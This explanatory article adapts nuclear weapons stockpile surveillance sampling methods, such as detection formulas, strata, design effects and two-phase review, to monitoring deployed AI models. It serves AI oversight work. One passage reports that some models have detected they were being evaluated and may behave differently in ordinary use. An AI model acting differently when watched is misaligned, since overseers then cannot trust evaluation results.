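# Sampling Deployed AI Models for Defects, with Methods from Weapons Stockpile Surveillance

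## What is stockpile surveillance, and what would its equivalent be for an AI model?

Stockpile surveillance is the repeated testing of a random sample of stored weapons to find defects in the whole stock. Every year, engineers in the United States take a few nuclear weapons of each type out of service, dismantle them, test the parts, and estimate from the results how many of the remaining weapons are likely to work. The armed forces do much the same with bullets, missiles and conventional bombs.

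A company that releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a similar problem. It tests the model before release, but once many people are using the model, the company wants to know whether it still behaves acceptably and cannot check every answer. Weapons engineers have about sixty years of practice in checking a few units to judge the rest. Their method applies to AI mostly by analogy, and the analogy is good in some places and poor in others.

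### Why engineers sample

Customers do much of the testing for most manufactured goods. When a car with a bad alternator stops on the road, the owner complains, and after enough complaints the maker learns of the fault. A warhead sits in storage for decades, so a corroded contact inside it can go unnoticed until someone tries to use the weapon. Engineers can't thoroughly test every warhead, because doing so would destroy the stockpile. Vander Wiel, Wilson and colleagues point out in *A Random Onset Model for Degradation of High-Reliability Systems* that the most definitive tests usually destroy the unit (the single item that engineers draw and test), so each unit gets at most one test.

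*A Sampling Methodology for INSURV Material Inspections*, which concerns the US Navy's ship inspectors, uses portable CO2 bottles as its example. The inspectors check some of the bottles on board and draw a conclusion about all of them. Suppose a ship carries ten bottles, and two are empty. The ten bottles are the population. The share of bad ones, here 20 percent, is the defect fraction, which the inspector does not know. She picks two bottles at random as her sample. The chance that both are full is 8/10 × 7/9, or about 62 percent, so the chance that at least one is empty is about 38 percent. That second figure is the detection confidence. If she picks five bottles, it rises to about 78 percent.

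A detection confidence depends on the assumed defect fraction. The 38 percent figure applies only if a fifth of the bottles are empty. It also requires the inspector to choose bottles at random. If damp has ruined the bottles in the engine room and she takes the two nearest the door, the calculation no longer applies. Her scale may also be out of adjustment and register a full bottle as empty. This is a false alarm, a test result that signals a defect where there is none.

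A clean test result also becomes less informative about a stockpile's current condition as time passes. Vander Wiel and colleagues built a simple statistical model of a stockpile that most likely starts out more than 99 percent reliable. Each year it has about a 2 percent chance of beginning to deteriorate, after which it loses roughly 1 percent of its reliability a year. They supposed that engineers test 11 units a year for 15 years, find nothing wrong, and stop. The median estimate of reliability stays at 100 percent for the following decade, but the lower bounds immediately start to fall by about 1 percent a year. The speed of that decline follows largely from the deterioration rate they assumed, so it is not a measurement of a real stockpile. Whatever the exact figures, if decay can begin in any year, 15 years of clean tests don't show that the stockpile is still sound in the twentieth.

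### One year in the US nuclear programme

Surveillance of US nuclear weapons began in the mid-1960s, when the country was still testing nuclear devices underground, which it did until the early 1990s. According to the National Academies, there were too few of these tests to give a statistical basis for confidence in the stockpile. In the last decade of testing, the government exploded one stockpile system a year for this purpose. Nearly all of them were newly built, so the tests provided little information about older weapons.

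Each yearly cycle starts with engineers pulling a random sample of weapons from the stockpile. *Stockpile surveillance program overview*, a Sandia Lab News article from the early 2000s, puts the sample at 11 weapons from each of the nine types then in service, about 100 in all. Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, put it at about 13 per type in a talk summarised in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*. According to both sources, the sample size is meant to give a 90 percent chance of finding, within two years, a defect that affects a tenth of the weapons.

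Technicians at the Pantex Plant near Amarillo, Texas, then take the weapons apart in a controlled way, looking for anything abnormal and preserving the components for later tests. They inspect the outside of each component and use imaging systems to see the inside, which does no damage. Coggeshall (2021), in *Weapons surveillance*, quotes an engineer at Los Alamos, another of the three laboratories, who thinks of it as "a health checkup". A smaller number of weapons go on to destructive tests, in which technicians use up batteries and explosive components, for instance, to see how they would have operated.

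Typically eight of the 11 go to Sandia's test laboratory at Pantex for more than 400 tests. About 80 of these are principal tests, which start with the weapon as a whole, and 320 are supplementary tests of other fuzing options and some separate components. The laboratory runs some of the tests at the coldest and hottest temperatures at which the weapon must work.

At least three of the 11 are used in flight tests. Engineers remove the nuclear package and rebuild the rest as a joint test assembly. According to the Department of Energy (2024), this assembly contains surrogate material in place of the nuclear material and may carry instruments that transmit measurements during the flight. An Air Force or Navy unit then drops or launches it much as it would the real weapon, so the test also covers the aircraft or missile, the crew and the procedures. The landing destroys a missile, so engineers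 have to reconstruct anything that went wrong from the transmitted data and what observers saw.

When a test reveals an anomaly in a part that Sandia designed, a Sandia engineer decides whether it could affect safety or reliability. If it could, the engineer opens a "significant finding investigation" and brings in people who know the weapon. They look for the cause, estimate the impact and recommend a correction, which the design groups can accept or reject. An investigation can last several annual cycles before the laboratories close it.

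Federal law requires a yearly assessment that draws on all of this. Under the statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, the heads of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which would direct the use of the weapons, must assess every weapon type for which they are responsible and report by December 1. Each laboratory must set up a "red team", with experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge its conclusions. The reports must state whether any underground nuclear test is necessary. They must also disclose anything that hampers the officials in making an accurate assessment, a duty worth copying elsewhere. The secretaries of defense and energy must pass the reports to the president, unaltered, by February 1, and the president must send them to Congress by March 15. In the 28th cycle, which ended in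 fiscal year 2024, the laboratory directors judged the stockpile safe, secure and effective and saw no need for an explosive test.

### Other industries' answers

Random sampling is only one way to keep watch over a product after it leaves the factory. Young and Moulton (2014), in *Applicability of Industrial Test and Evaluation Practices to Nuclear Weapons*, went looking for cheaper ones on Sandia's behalf. They picked products that share some awkward traits with warheads, such as small production runs, long dormancy and the capacity to kill many people, and found five strategies:

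- NASA concentrates on preventing defects. It tests spacecraft fully at every stage of assembly and has no test programme after production, since nobody can reach the hardware once it is in space.
- A maker of rocket motors works out the physics and chemistry of how its materials age. It then tests two or three samples a year, or fewer, to see whether the predictions hold. A mismatch means that the theory lacks some ageing mechanism, and an investigation starts.
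- In aviation, many components run checks on themselves and store the results. Maintenance engineers use this mass of data to predict failures and replace parts before they happen.
- Drug makers print an expiry date, typically one to five years after manufacture, and guarantee nothing beyond it, even though the product may be good for much longer.
- The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo kept failing in the Second World War after periods in storage. Engineers and submariners tracked down a well-hidden defect by testing torpedoes together, under conditions as close as possible to actual use.

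Young and Moulton think none of these approaches would suit nuclear weapons unchanged, and they recommend a mixture. Their paper surveys industry practice but doesn't measure how many defects each approach catches, so it can't rank them. It does include a warning about testing too much. The military once handled and tested its stored electronic equipment frequently, and in up to half of the tests the procedure either caused a failure or rejected a sound unit. Reliability improved considerably when the services reduced or stopped the periodic tests.

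Of the five cases, an AI model most resembles the aircraft because, unlike a stored weapon, it is in constant use and its operator can record what it does. The usual practice of testing a model heavily before release is closer to NASA's. But a spacecraft transmits data about its condition after launch, whereas learning as much about a released model depends on whether someone monitors it.

### What a deployed model consists of

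Most AI models that people now use directly are language models. The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, and the developer normally freezes them at release. They do not wear out and are the same for every user.

The weights do nothing by themselves. A bank that offers its customers an AI assistant also needs a serving stack, the hardware and software that run the weights and return the outputs. Around this the bank builds a scaffold, which includes standing instructions about what the assistant may discuss, a tool that looks up account balances, and perhaps a second, smaller model that blocks unsuitable answers. When a customer types a question, the scaffold adds the instructions and account data, the serving stack runs the whole text through the weights, and the filter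 checks the answer before the customer sees it. The customer is also part of the system, because much of the outcome depends on what he asks and what he does with the reply. If the bank rewrites its instructions or a cloud company installs new chips, the assistant may behave differently even though the weights haven't changed.

This is one reason why tests before release are not enough. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several more in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers run most of these tests in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. The software that runs a model also usually picks each next piece of text partly by chance, so the same request can produce a slightly or very different answer the second time. A single pass in a test is therefore weaker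 evidence than it looks. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use, a problem that does not arise with warheads.

Rao and colleagues collected expert opinion and known cases from 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. The cases show that good test results sometimes mislead, but Rao and colleagues don't estimate how often. They list invented facts, flattery of the user and security holes among the problems that have surfaced after release.

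### Where the analogy bends

A weapons test uses up hardware that may be irreplaceable, and it takes time in a specialist laboratory or on a bomber. A test of an AI model uses some computing and leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can send a model the same request a thousand times and count the bad answers. Weapons engineers accept small samples out of necessity, and their sample sizes are no guide to how many tests are practical for AI, though judging the outputs may well cost more than producing them.

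Copies of a model also differ from warheads in that they are identical, whereas each warhead of a given type has its own history of heat, damp and handling. If a model's weights contain a flaw, every copy has it, so sampling more copies adds no information. Weapons can have flaws of this kind too, since a design error can be present in every unit of a type. How the model is used does vary, so the natural unit to sample is something like a request or a conversation, and the defect fraction is the share of those that go wrong.

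Young and Moulton report that some weapons engineers have regarded built-in sensors as the "holy grail" of testing, but safety concerns and technical obstacles have kept them from wide use in warheads. A deployed AI model can leave a record every time someone uses it. Sandia has to imitate use with centrifuges and test flights, whereas customers use a deployed model all day. Unlike a voltmeter reading, however, a stored conversation does not directly show whether there is a defect, so a person or another model still has to judge whether the answer was acceptable.

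AI systems also have no agreed monitoring schedule. The weapons laboratories work to a December deadline that Congress set by law, whereas NIST (2026) still lists how often to monitor a deployed system as an open question.

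## When one model serves millions of people, what should be sampled?

An operator has to decide what to count before it can decide how often to check a deployed model. Warheads are separate objects, but the operator can divide AI traffic into units in several ways, each of which gives "defect fraction" a different meaning.

Suppose that 1,000 customers use the bank's AI assistant in a day, each asks ten questions in a single conversation, and the assistant misstates a fee in 20 answers. Then 0.2 percent of its 10,000 answers are wrong. If the 20 mistakes fall in different conversations, 2 percent of conversations contain a mistake. If four customers get five wrong answers each, only 0.4 percent do.

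### The choice of unit

For example, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01 percent of messages did. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15 percent of users and 0.03 percent of messages. These figures describe the users' state rather than faults in the model, but faults would show the same gap, because a person with one alarming message usually sends many ordinary ones too. OpenAI's figures for suicide, 0.15 percent of users and 0.05 percent of messages, aren't comparable with each other because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

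An operator could choose any of at least seven units:

| Unit | What a defect fraction of 1 percent means | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One answer in 100 is unacceptable | Each answer stands alone |
| Conversation | One conversation in 100 contains a failure | Trouble builds up over many messages |
| Agent task | One job in 100 goes wrong | The model works through many steps |
| User | One person in 100 met a failure in a given period | The operator wants to know how many people a problem affects |
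| Server | One machine in 100 returns faulty outputs | Hardware or software differs between machines |
| Customer deployment | One customer's product in 100 misbehaves | The scaffold may be at fault |
| Fine-tuned variant | One retrained version in 100 has the flaw | Further training has changed the weights |

A single request is the easiest unit to sample and judge, but some failures are not visible in one request. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be scattered across messages or appear within an otherwise ordinary conversation. It also reports that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. A reviewer who reads isolated messages could easily miss both problems. If the unit is a whole conversation, however, the share that fail rises when customers start to chat for longer, even if the model answers exactly as before, because a longer conversation offers more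 chances to fail.

Many models also work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses one whole agent session as the unit, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, grades each session from its complete log. A session can contain several failures, but the paper's statistical method requires exactly one label per session, so the grader records the failure whose prevention would have improved the outcome most, or a success if it finds none. Because lesser failures are not counted this way, the paper also tries a version in which the grader may list several.

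### Shared flaws and local faults

Since every copy of a model shares any flaw in the weights, the useful question is which inputs expose it.

Even then, the count depends on how many times each prompt is tried. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment with two small models and AIRBench, a set of prompts for testing whether a model gives unsafe answers. With five answers per prompt, 7.50 percent of the answers from one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, were unsafe, and 771 prompts had produced at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, the unsafe share was almost the same, at 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts had risen to 1,554. For the other model, Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63 percent while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290. The defect fraction per answer was therefore stable, but the defect fraction per prompt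 means little without the number of tries. The per-prompt figure still matters to a large operator, because if thousands of people ask the same question, a prompt that fails once in 150 tries will fail for some of them.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the model but also on how the tester tries to provoke the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method. Because changing any of these four test conditions changes the rate even when the model stays the same, Kaur concludes that the rate is not a property of the model.

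A fault in one pool of servers is much more like a weapon defect, since some units have it and others don't. Anthropic's Claude models had such a fault in 2025, when some requests went to wrongly configured servers. Suppose a company runs 50 servers with equal traffic, and one of them garbles a tenth of its answers. Only 0.2 percent of all answers are then garbled, which is easy to miss among the model's ordinary mistakes. An engineer who sends the same set of requests to every server has a good chance of finding the faulty one, because differences in the requests can't explain its higher error rate.

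Customer deployments share the weights but differ in their scaffolds, so a fault in one customer's instructions is no evidence about another's. A fine-tuned variant has different weights from the original model, so a clean record for the original is only weak evidence about the variant. The operator needs to sample the variant separately.

### Strata, and the trouble with subpopulations

In simple random sampling, every unit has the same chance of selection. The method needs no prior knowledge of the traffic, but small groups barely appear in the sample. If one request in 1,000 is in Icelandic, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two Icelandic requests.

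Stratified sampling avoids this. The operator divides the traffic into strata, for instance by language or hardware platform, and draws a random sample from each. To get the overall defect fraction, the operator multiplies each stratum's defect fraction by its share of the traffic and adds the results.

The operator also has to decide how to divide the tests among different kinds of task. *FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing the weaknesses of language models, sorts test tasks into 25 groups and treats three tests per group as the minimum for a usable failure rate. With 25 tests or fewer, some groups must fall below that minimum, and the paper favours allocating tests in proportion to group size because equal shares would give each group only about one. With about 100 tests or more, equal shares did slightly better because they gave the small groups enough tests.

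The weapons laboratories sample each weapon type separately every year, treating each type as a stratum. This works well if the weapons of one type are much alike, but it causes problems when a type contains subpopulations, such as batches with different parts or storage histories.

Raboin (2013), in *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, lists the sample sizes that meet the programme's 90 percent detection goal. Engineers need 22 tests over two years for a population of 532 or more, but still 18 for a population of 100 and 11 for one of 20. Testing batches separately therefore takes more tests in total. Engineers can test 600 weapons as one population with 22 tests, but if the weapons consist of six batches of 100, they need 108 tests to give every batch the same assurance.

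With only 22 tests spread over the whole stock, testers would have about a 98 percent chance of noticing that one batch had failed completely. If just ten of the 100 weapons in that batch were bad, the chance of drawing even one would be about 31 percent.

The laboratories have long known about this. Hamada, Robertson and Bierbaum (2011), in *Surveillance Metrics Sensitivity Study*, write that the stockpile is not homogeneous and that they had not fully explored what this means for measured data. They warn that if only a subset of weapons is going bad at a given time, engineers need several samples a year to notice promptly. *The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero*, a set of Sandia slides by Fernandez (2011), lists "Subpopulations" as the only entry on a page headed "Challenges". Small populations can also cause errors in calculating the sample size. Darby, in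 *Sample sizes for confidence limits for reliability*, found that one technique used at Sandia underestimated the number of tests required, which made little difference for a large stock but mattered for a small one.

An AI operator can acquire subpopulations much faster than an arsenal can. Four hardware platforms, ten languages and 50 large customers make 2,000 combinations. The operator rarely runs out of requests to sample, since even a stratum with only 20 requests a day yields about 7,300 a year. But reviewers can't read them all, so the operator has to choose which differences warrant a separate stratum.

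### Why 5,000 messages can be worth 850

Reviewers work faster when messages come from the same conversation, because they already know the context. Operators can take advantage of this with cluster sampling, in which they draw whole groups, such as conversations, at random and examine many or all of the units in each.

The saving has a price. Messages within a conversation resemble one another, so each extra message adds less information than a message from somewhere else would. A customer with an unusual mortgage may get ten wrong answers for one and the same reason. The design effect measures the loss:

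design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of messages per conversation, and r is the correlation between messages in the same conversation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) takes the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish and defines r as the share of the total variation that lies between groups. Messages from one conversation are no more alike than any others when r is 0, and they all pass or fail together when r is 1, so each conversation then counts as a single message. The formula comes from adding up variances. Each message contributes its own variance, plus r times that variance for each of the other m − 1 messages in the conversation.

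Suppose a reviewer reads 100 conversations with 50 messages each, and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the effective sample size is 5,000 / 5.9, or about 850 independent messages. The margin of error is √5.9, or about 2.4, times as wide as it would be for 5,000 independent messages.

If the reviewer had read five messages from each of 1,000 conversations, the design effect would have been 1.4 and the effective sample size about 3,570. Reading more messages from the same conversation soon adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective sample size from one cluster can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.1, a conversation provides at most as much information as ten independent messages, and its first 50 messages already provide as much as 8.5.

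The same paper applies the formula to graders. In its test, AI models judged each item in VerifyBench, a test collection, ten times. The correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Having the same grader judge a conversation again is therefore a poor substitute for sampling another conversation.

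An operator has to estimate r from its own traffic, and r can be well above 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. By coincidence, the design effect was again 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

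Correlation also depends on what one measures. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) examined 202 conversations between people and AI models, with 11,639 pairs of turns. Its method is slightly different because it uses the correlation between one turn and the next. The effective sample size was 435 for running totals, which carry every earlier turn forward, and 10,394 for the change in meaning from one turn to the next. Of 81 associations that looked statistically significant when Schessl treated all turns as independent, 34 (42 percent) were no longer significant after correction. All the conversations came from five German-speaking users, so the 42 percent may not hold elsewhere, and conversations by the same user may be alike.

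The number of clusters matters even after correcting for the design effect. In Anglin's simulation of 20 people with about 30 texts each, intervals with that correction contained the true value 93 percent of the time instead of the intended 95 percent. A further correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7 percent.

### Screening everything, reviewing a little

Serious failures are usually rare, so a reviewer who reads random conversations spends nearly all her time on good ones. Two-phase sampling uses a cheap classifier to direct her effort. The classifier screens all the traffic, and she then reviews a random part of what it flagged and a random part of what it did not. (Statisticians often keep the term for designs in which the cheap screen covers only a large first sample. If it covers everything, they would call this stratified sampling, with the flag as the stratum.)

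Suppose a model holds a million conversations in a month, and a classifier flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged conversations and find 100 bad ones. They read another 500 from the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find one. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 20 flagged conversations, and each unflagged one represents 1,980 unflagged conversations. The estimated total is 100 × 20 + 1 × 1,980 = 3,980 bad conversations, or about 0.4 percent. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 101 out of 1,000, or about 10 percent.

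If the reviewers had read only flagged traffic, they would have counted about 2,000 bad conversations without knowing that the classifier had missed roughly as many. Their total would also have changed whenever someone adjusted the classifier, even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its mental health figures that catching a useful share of rare cases requires accepting false alarms. A raw count of flags therefore includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases.

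The estimate in this example is unstable because half of it comes from one unflagged conversation. If the reviewers had found no defects in the unflagged sample, the estimate would have been 0.2 percent, and if they had found two, it would have been 0.6 percent. They could make the estimate more stable by reading more unflagged conversations. If they read 5,000, each would represent only 198.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses a finer version of this every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a classifier. A small constant in the formula gives even the safest-looking item some chance. A language model then labels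 the sample, and Pinterest calculates the estimate by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

At the same labelling budget, this method put 6 to 11 times as large a share of rule-breaking items into the sample as selection by views alone. In Dobi and colleagues' tests on simulated data, weighting by the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46 percent. Raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few selected items that had been unlikely to be chosen then carried very large weights.

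With a worse simulated classifier, the estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the truth, but its margin of error grew by up to 63 percent. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which concerns a European Union law on online platforms, argues for the same conclusion, that a poor classifier makes the sampling less efficient but cannot bias the result as long as people judge random samples from every stratum. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies similar weighting to models that write code. One of its estimators divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the result steadier when the chances of selection are very unequal.

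Some researchers leave targeted cases out of the rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, uses one sample drawn in proportion to traffic and another enriched with messages that depend on something said much earlier. It estimates all traffic rates from the proportional sample, in which 3.4 percent of messages were of this kind, and uses the enriched sample to study such messages in detail. This is simpler than weighting, but the targeted reviews don't make the overall rate more precise.

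User complaints have the same defect as flagged traffic, and nobody controls how they arise. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms and do not report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. The problem may be worse with AI, because a customer who gets a wrong but plausible account balance may never find out, and someone who talks a model into giving forbidden instructions has no reason to complain. Complaints can reveal a failure no one thought to look for, but they cannot show how common it is.

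### Traffic that no one can draw

All these methods need a list of units to draw from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. Weights can correct for units that had a low chance of selection, but not for units missing from the frame, which had no chance. Suppose an operator logs 80 percent of conversations and 0.1 percent of those are bad. The defect fraction for all conversations could be anywhere from 0.08 percent, if none of the missing conversations are bad, to just over 20 percent, if they all are. The operator can narrow this range only by assuming that the missing conversations resemble the logged ones, which is risky if, for example, hospitals and law firms are the most likely to refuse logging.

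Routine data cleaning causes some gaps in the sampling frame. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* excludes 795 sessions with no response from the agent and two that were too long for its grader to read. Both exclusions make sense for studying what agents write. In a monitoring programme, however, a missing response could itself be the defect, and very long sessions may be where defects are most likely. Pinterest handles a related problem by assigning a typical risk score to items that lack one, so that new content stays in the frame.

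Other gaps follow from how companies sell and use models. Rao and colleagues report that developers often can't see what other companies' applications do with a model's outputs, and that privacy promises to business customers may prevent the sharing of logs. Employees also use AI services through personal accounts, which their employers cannot monitor. Experts at the NIST workshops asked how anyone could monitor a model on a secure computer with no outside connection. A customer that hosts a private copy could draw the sample itself and send the developer only the counts, but the developer would have to trust the customer's sampling and grading.

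Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave the largest gap in what a developer can sample. The military knows how many warheads it has and where they are, but a developer that publishes its weights has no such list of copies. It can keep testing the original, but it doesn't know what people ask the downloaded copies, which scaffolds surround them, or how many people have fine-tuned them.

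## How many tests does it take to find a defect?

The number of tests depends mainly on how common the defect is and how sure the tester wants to be of finding it. Once a stock passes a few hundred units, its size makes little difference.

### The detection formula

The ship's inspector with ten CO2 bottles, two of them empty, had an 8/10 × 7/9 chance of drawing two full ones. The same multiplication works for any stock. Suppose there are N units, of which D are defective, and an engineer draws n of them at random without putting any back. The first is good with probability (N − D)/N. If it is, the stock has lost one good unit, so the second is good with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance that every unit in the sample is good, and the detection confidence is the rest:

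detection confidence = 1 − [(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. In a large stock, removing a few units hardly changes the mix, so every factor is close to 1 − p, where p is the defect fraction D/N. The formula then shrinks to:

detection confidence = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The number of tests needed for confidence C is n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p). For rare defects, this is about 2.3/p tests at 90 percent confidence and 3/p at 95 percent.

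### 22 weapons in two years

The weapons programme aims for a 90 percent chance of finding, within two years, a defect present in 10 percent of the stock. This goal appears in Raboin as the 90/90/2 rule, where the second 90 is the percentage of good weapons. In a large stock with such a defect, the probability that 22 randomly chosen weapons are all good is 0.9^22, or 9.8 percent, so 22 tests are the fewest that meet the target.

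A stricter rule, 90/95, applies while a weapon is in production. It aims for a 90 percent chance of catching a defect present in 5 percent of the units, which takes 45 tests in a large population. Technicians take apart randomly chosen new weapons, inspect them for what Raboin calls birth defects, and rebuild them. They inspect twice as many in the first year as in any later year of production. The stockpile rule replaces this one two years after production starts.

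Raboin prints tables of sample sizes for both rules, but the figures for small stocks are too low. They match those from the Sandia technique in which Darby found an error. The technique includes a smoothing step that in effect adds one defective unit to the population, so it overstates the chance of finding the defect.

| Weapons in stock | 90/90, Raboin | 90/90, correct | 90/95, Raboin | 90/95, correct |
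|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| 40 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 27 |
| 100 | 18 | 20 | 32 | 37 |
| 200 | 20 | 21 | 37 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| 2,131 or more | 22 | 22 | 45 | 45 |

If two weapons in a stock of 20 are bad, 11 tests have an 81 percent chance of finding one, not 90 percent. With the same correction, the earlier example of six batches of 100 weapons needs 120 tests in total for full assurance on each batch, not 108. Raboin notes that real warhead populations tend to be large, and the two techniques agree for large populations.

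The columns flatten out because, for a given defect rate, the chance of finding a defect depends mainly on how many units are tested. A cook who has stirred a pot of soup learns as much from one spoonful whether the pot holds two litres or 20. Small stocks need somewhat fewer tests because each good unit drawn noticeably raises the share of defective units among those left. The rarer the defect, the larger the stock must be before its size stops mattering. A 1 percent defect takes 137 tests in a stock of 200 and 217 in a stock of 2,000, while the large-population formula gives 230.

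Twenty-two tests often miss defects much rarer than the rule's target. In a large stock, they have a 68 percent chance of catching a defect that affects 5 percent of units and a 20 percent chance of catching one that affects 1 percent. Raboin regards the rule as a balance between what engineers would like to know and a reasonable number of tests. US aviation rules set a stricter standard, 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, for the strength of materials in parts whose failure alone would endanger an aircraft. Meeting that standard with pass/fail tests would take 299 tests with no failures.

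The count must also include only tests that could have revealed the defect. Some weapon faults appear only in flight, and the programme flies far fewer than 22 weapons of a type in two years. Energy department officials told Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, that three flight tests a year, or 12 over four years, gave a 90 percent chance of finding a fault present in 18 percent of the weapons (*Improvements Needed to DOE's Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Surveillance Program*, 1996). After a cut to two tests a year for land-based missiles, they said, the fault would have to be in 22 percent of the weapons for the same chance. The second figure looks optimistic, since the formula gives eight tests over four years only an 86 percent chance of finding such a fault, and the chance reaches 90 percent when 25 percent of the weapons are defective. Similarly, if an AI assistant fails only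 when it uses a search tool, a thousand tests without the tool cannot reveal the defect.

### What the "2" hides

Raboin objects to the time period in the rule. The 90 percent figure is cumulative, and a single year's 11 tests have only a 69 percent chance of finding the defect. If a manager cuts the sample to nine weapons a year but counts over three years, the total is 27 tests, and the official confidence rises from 90 to 94 percent even though the laboratories do less work each year. Raboin thinks this sends the wrong signal to outsiders, and proposes always reporting the yearly figure along with a cumulative one for the weapon's lifetime.

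The yearly figure is a clear improvement, but the lifetime figure has its own weakness, because any running total assumes that the defect was there from the first test. If a tenth of the weapons go bad at the start of the second year, only 11 of the 22 tests could have found the fault, and the true detection confidence is 69 percent again. The longer the period, the more tests may predate the defect. Bierbaum and Robertson (2013), in *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items*, a Sandia paper on devices such as missiles and airbags, warn that early tests can make detection confidence look too high when defects are latent. They recommend counting only recent tests, over a window that depends on the components. They also recommend sampling regularly, because some faults develop quickly.

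For an AI model, the window should normally start no earlier than the last change to the weights, the serving stack or the scaffold. If a company rewrites its assistant's instructions every week, it can't pool a year of clean tests, because they were run on different versions of the product.

Accounts of the US programme disagree about both the yearly number of tests and the period. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Flexible Defense* gives about ten warheads of each type a year. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Stockpile Surveillance Testing* (2001), an audit of the energy department, gives an average of 11, and GAO's figure of 40 to 44 over four years is about the same rate. These differences are minor, since ten a year gives 88 percent confidence over two years and Hruby's figure of about 13 gives 94 percent. The period matters more. Fernandez describes the rule as "90-10-3", meaning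 that the defect should be found in under three years. At 11 a year, three years of tests would give 97 percent confidence, so reaching 90 percent in that time would take only seven or eight weapons a year.

### Rare faults in AI

A fault in a tenth of all answers would be intolerable in most AI products, and users would probably notice it before any sampling programme did. The faults worth sampling for are much rarer, and the number of tests grows in proportion:

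| Defect fraction | Tests for 50% confidence | Tests for 90% | Tests for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 2,302,584 | 4,605,168 |

Raising confidence from 90 to 99 percent doubles the number of tests, and finding a defect ten times as rare takes ten times as many. A model can produce 23,000 answers quickly, but someone has to judge them, which at two minutes each takes about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks for one reviewer. For a fault that occurs in one request in a million, the review would take 38 years. A service that handles ten million requests a day would produce ten of these faulty answers every day.

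These figures assume independent draws from real traffic. Messages from the same conversation provide less information than independent ones, and a design effect of 5.9, as in the earlier examples, would raise the number of tests required from 23,000 to roughly 136,000. Sending one prompt 23,000 times measures only how often that prompt fails. Getting the same assurance for each of ten languages takes 23,000 tests per language, or 230,000 in total.

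As in the weapons table, the number of tests needed grows little as the population gets larger, which does help the operator. It needs 23,000 tests whether it handles ten million requests or ten billion. For a small customer with 50,000 requests in the period, five of them bad, it still needs about 18,500.

The size of the population matters a great deal if the operator cares about the number of bad answers rather than their share. The US Department of Agriculture's animal health agency, APHIS, has the same problem when it looks for disease in a herd. In the worked examples in APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, the test detects 86 percent of infected animals. If ten animals are infected, a vet must test 59 animals in a herd of 200 to detect the infection, but 300 in a herd of 1,000, which is about 30 percent of the herd in both cases.

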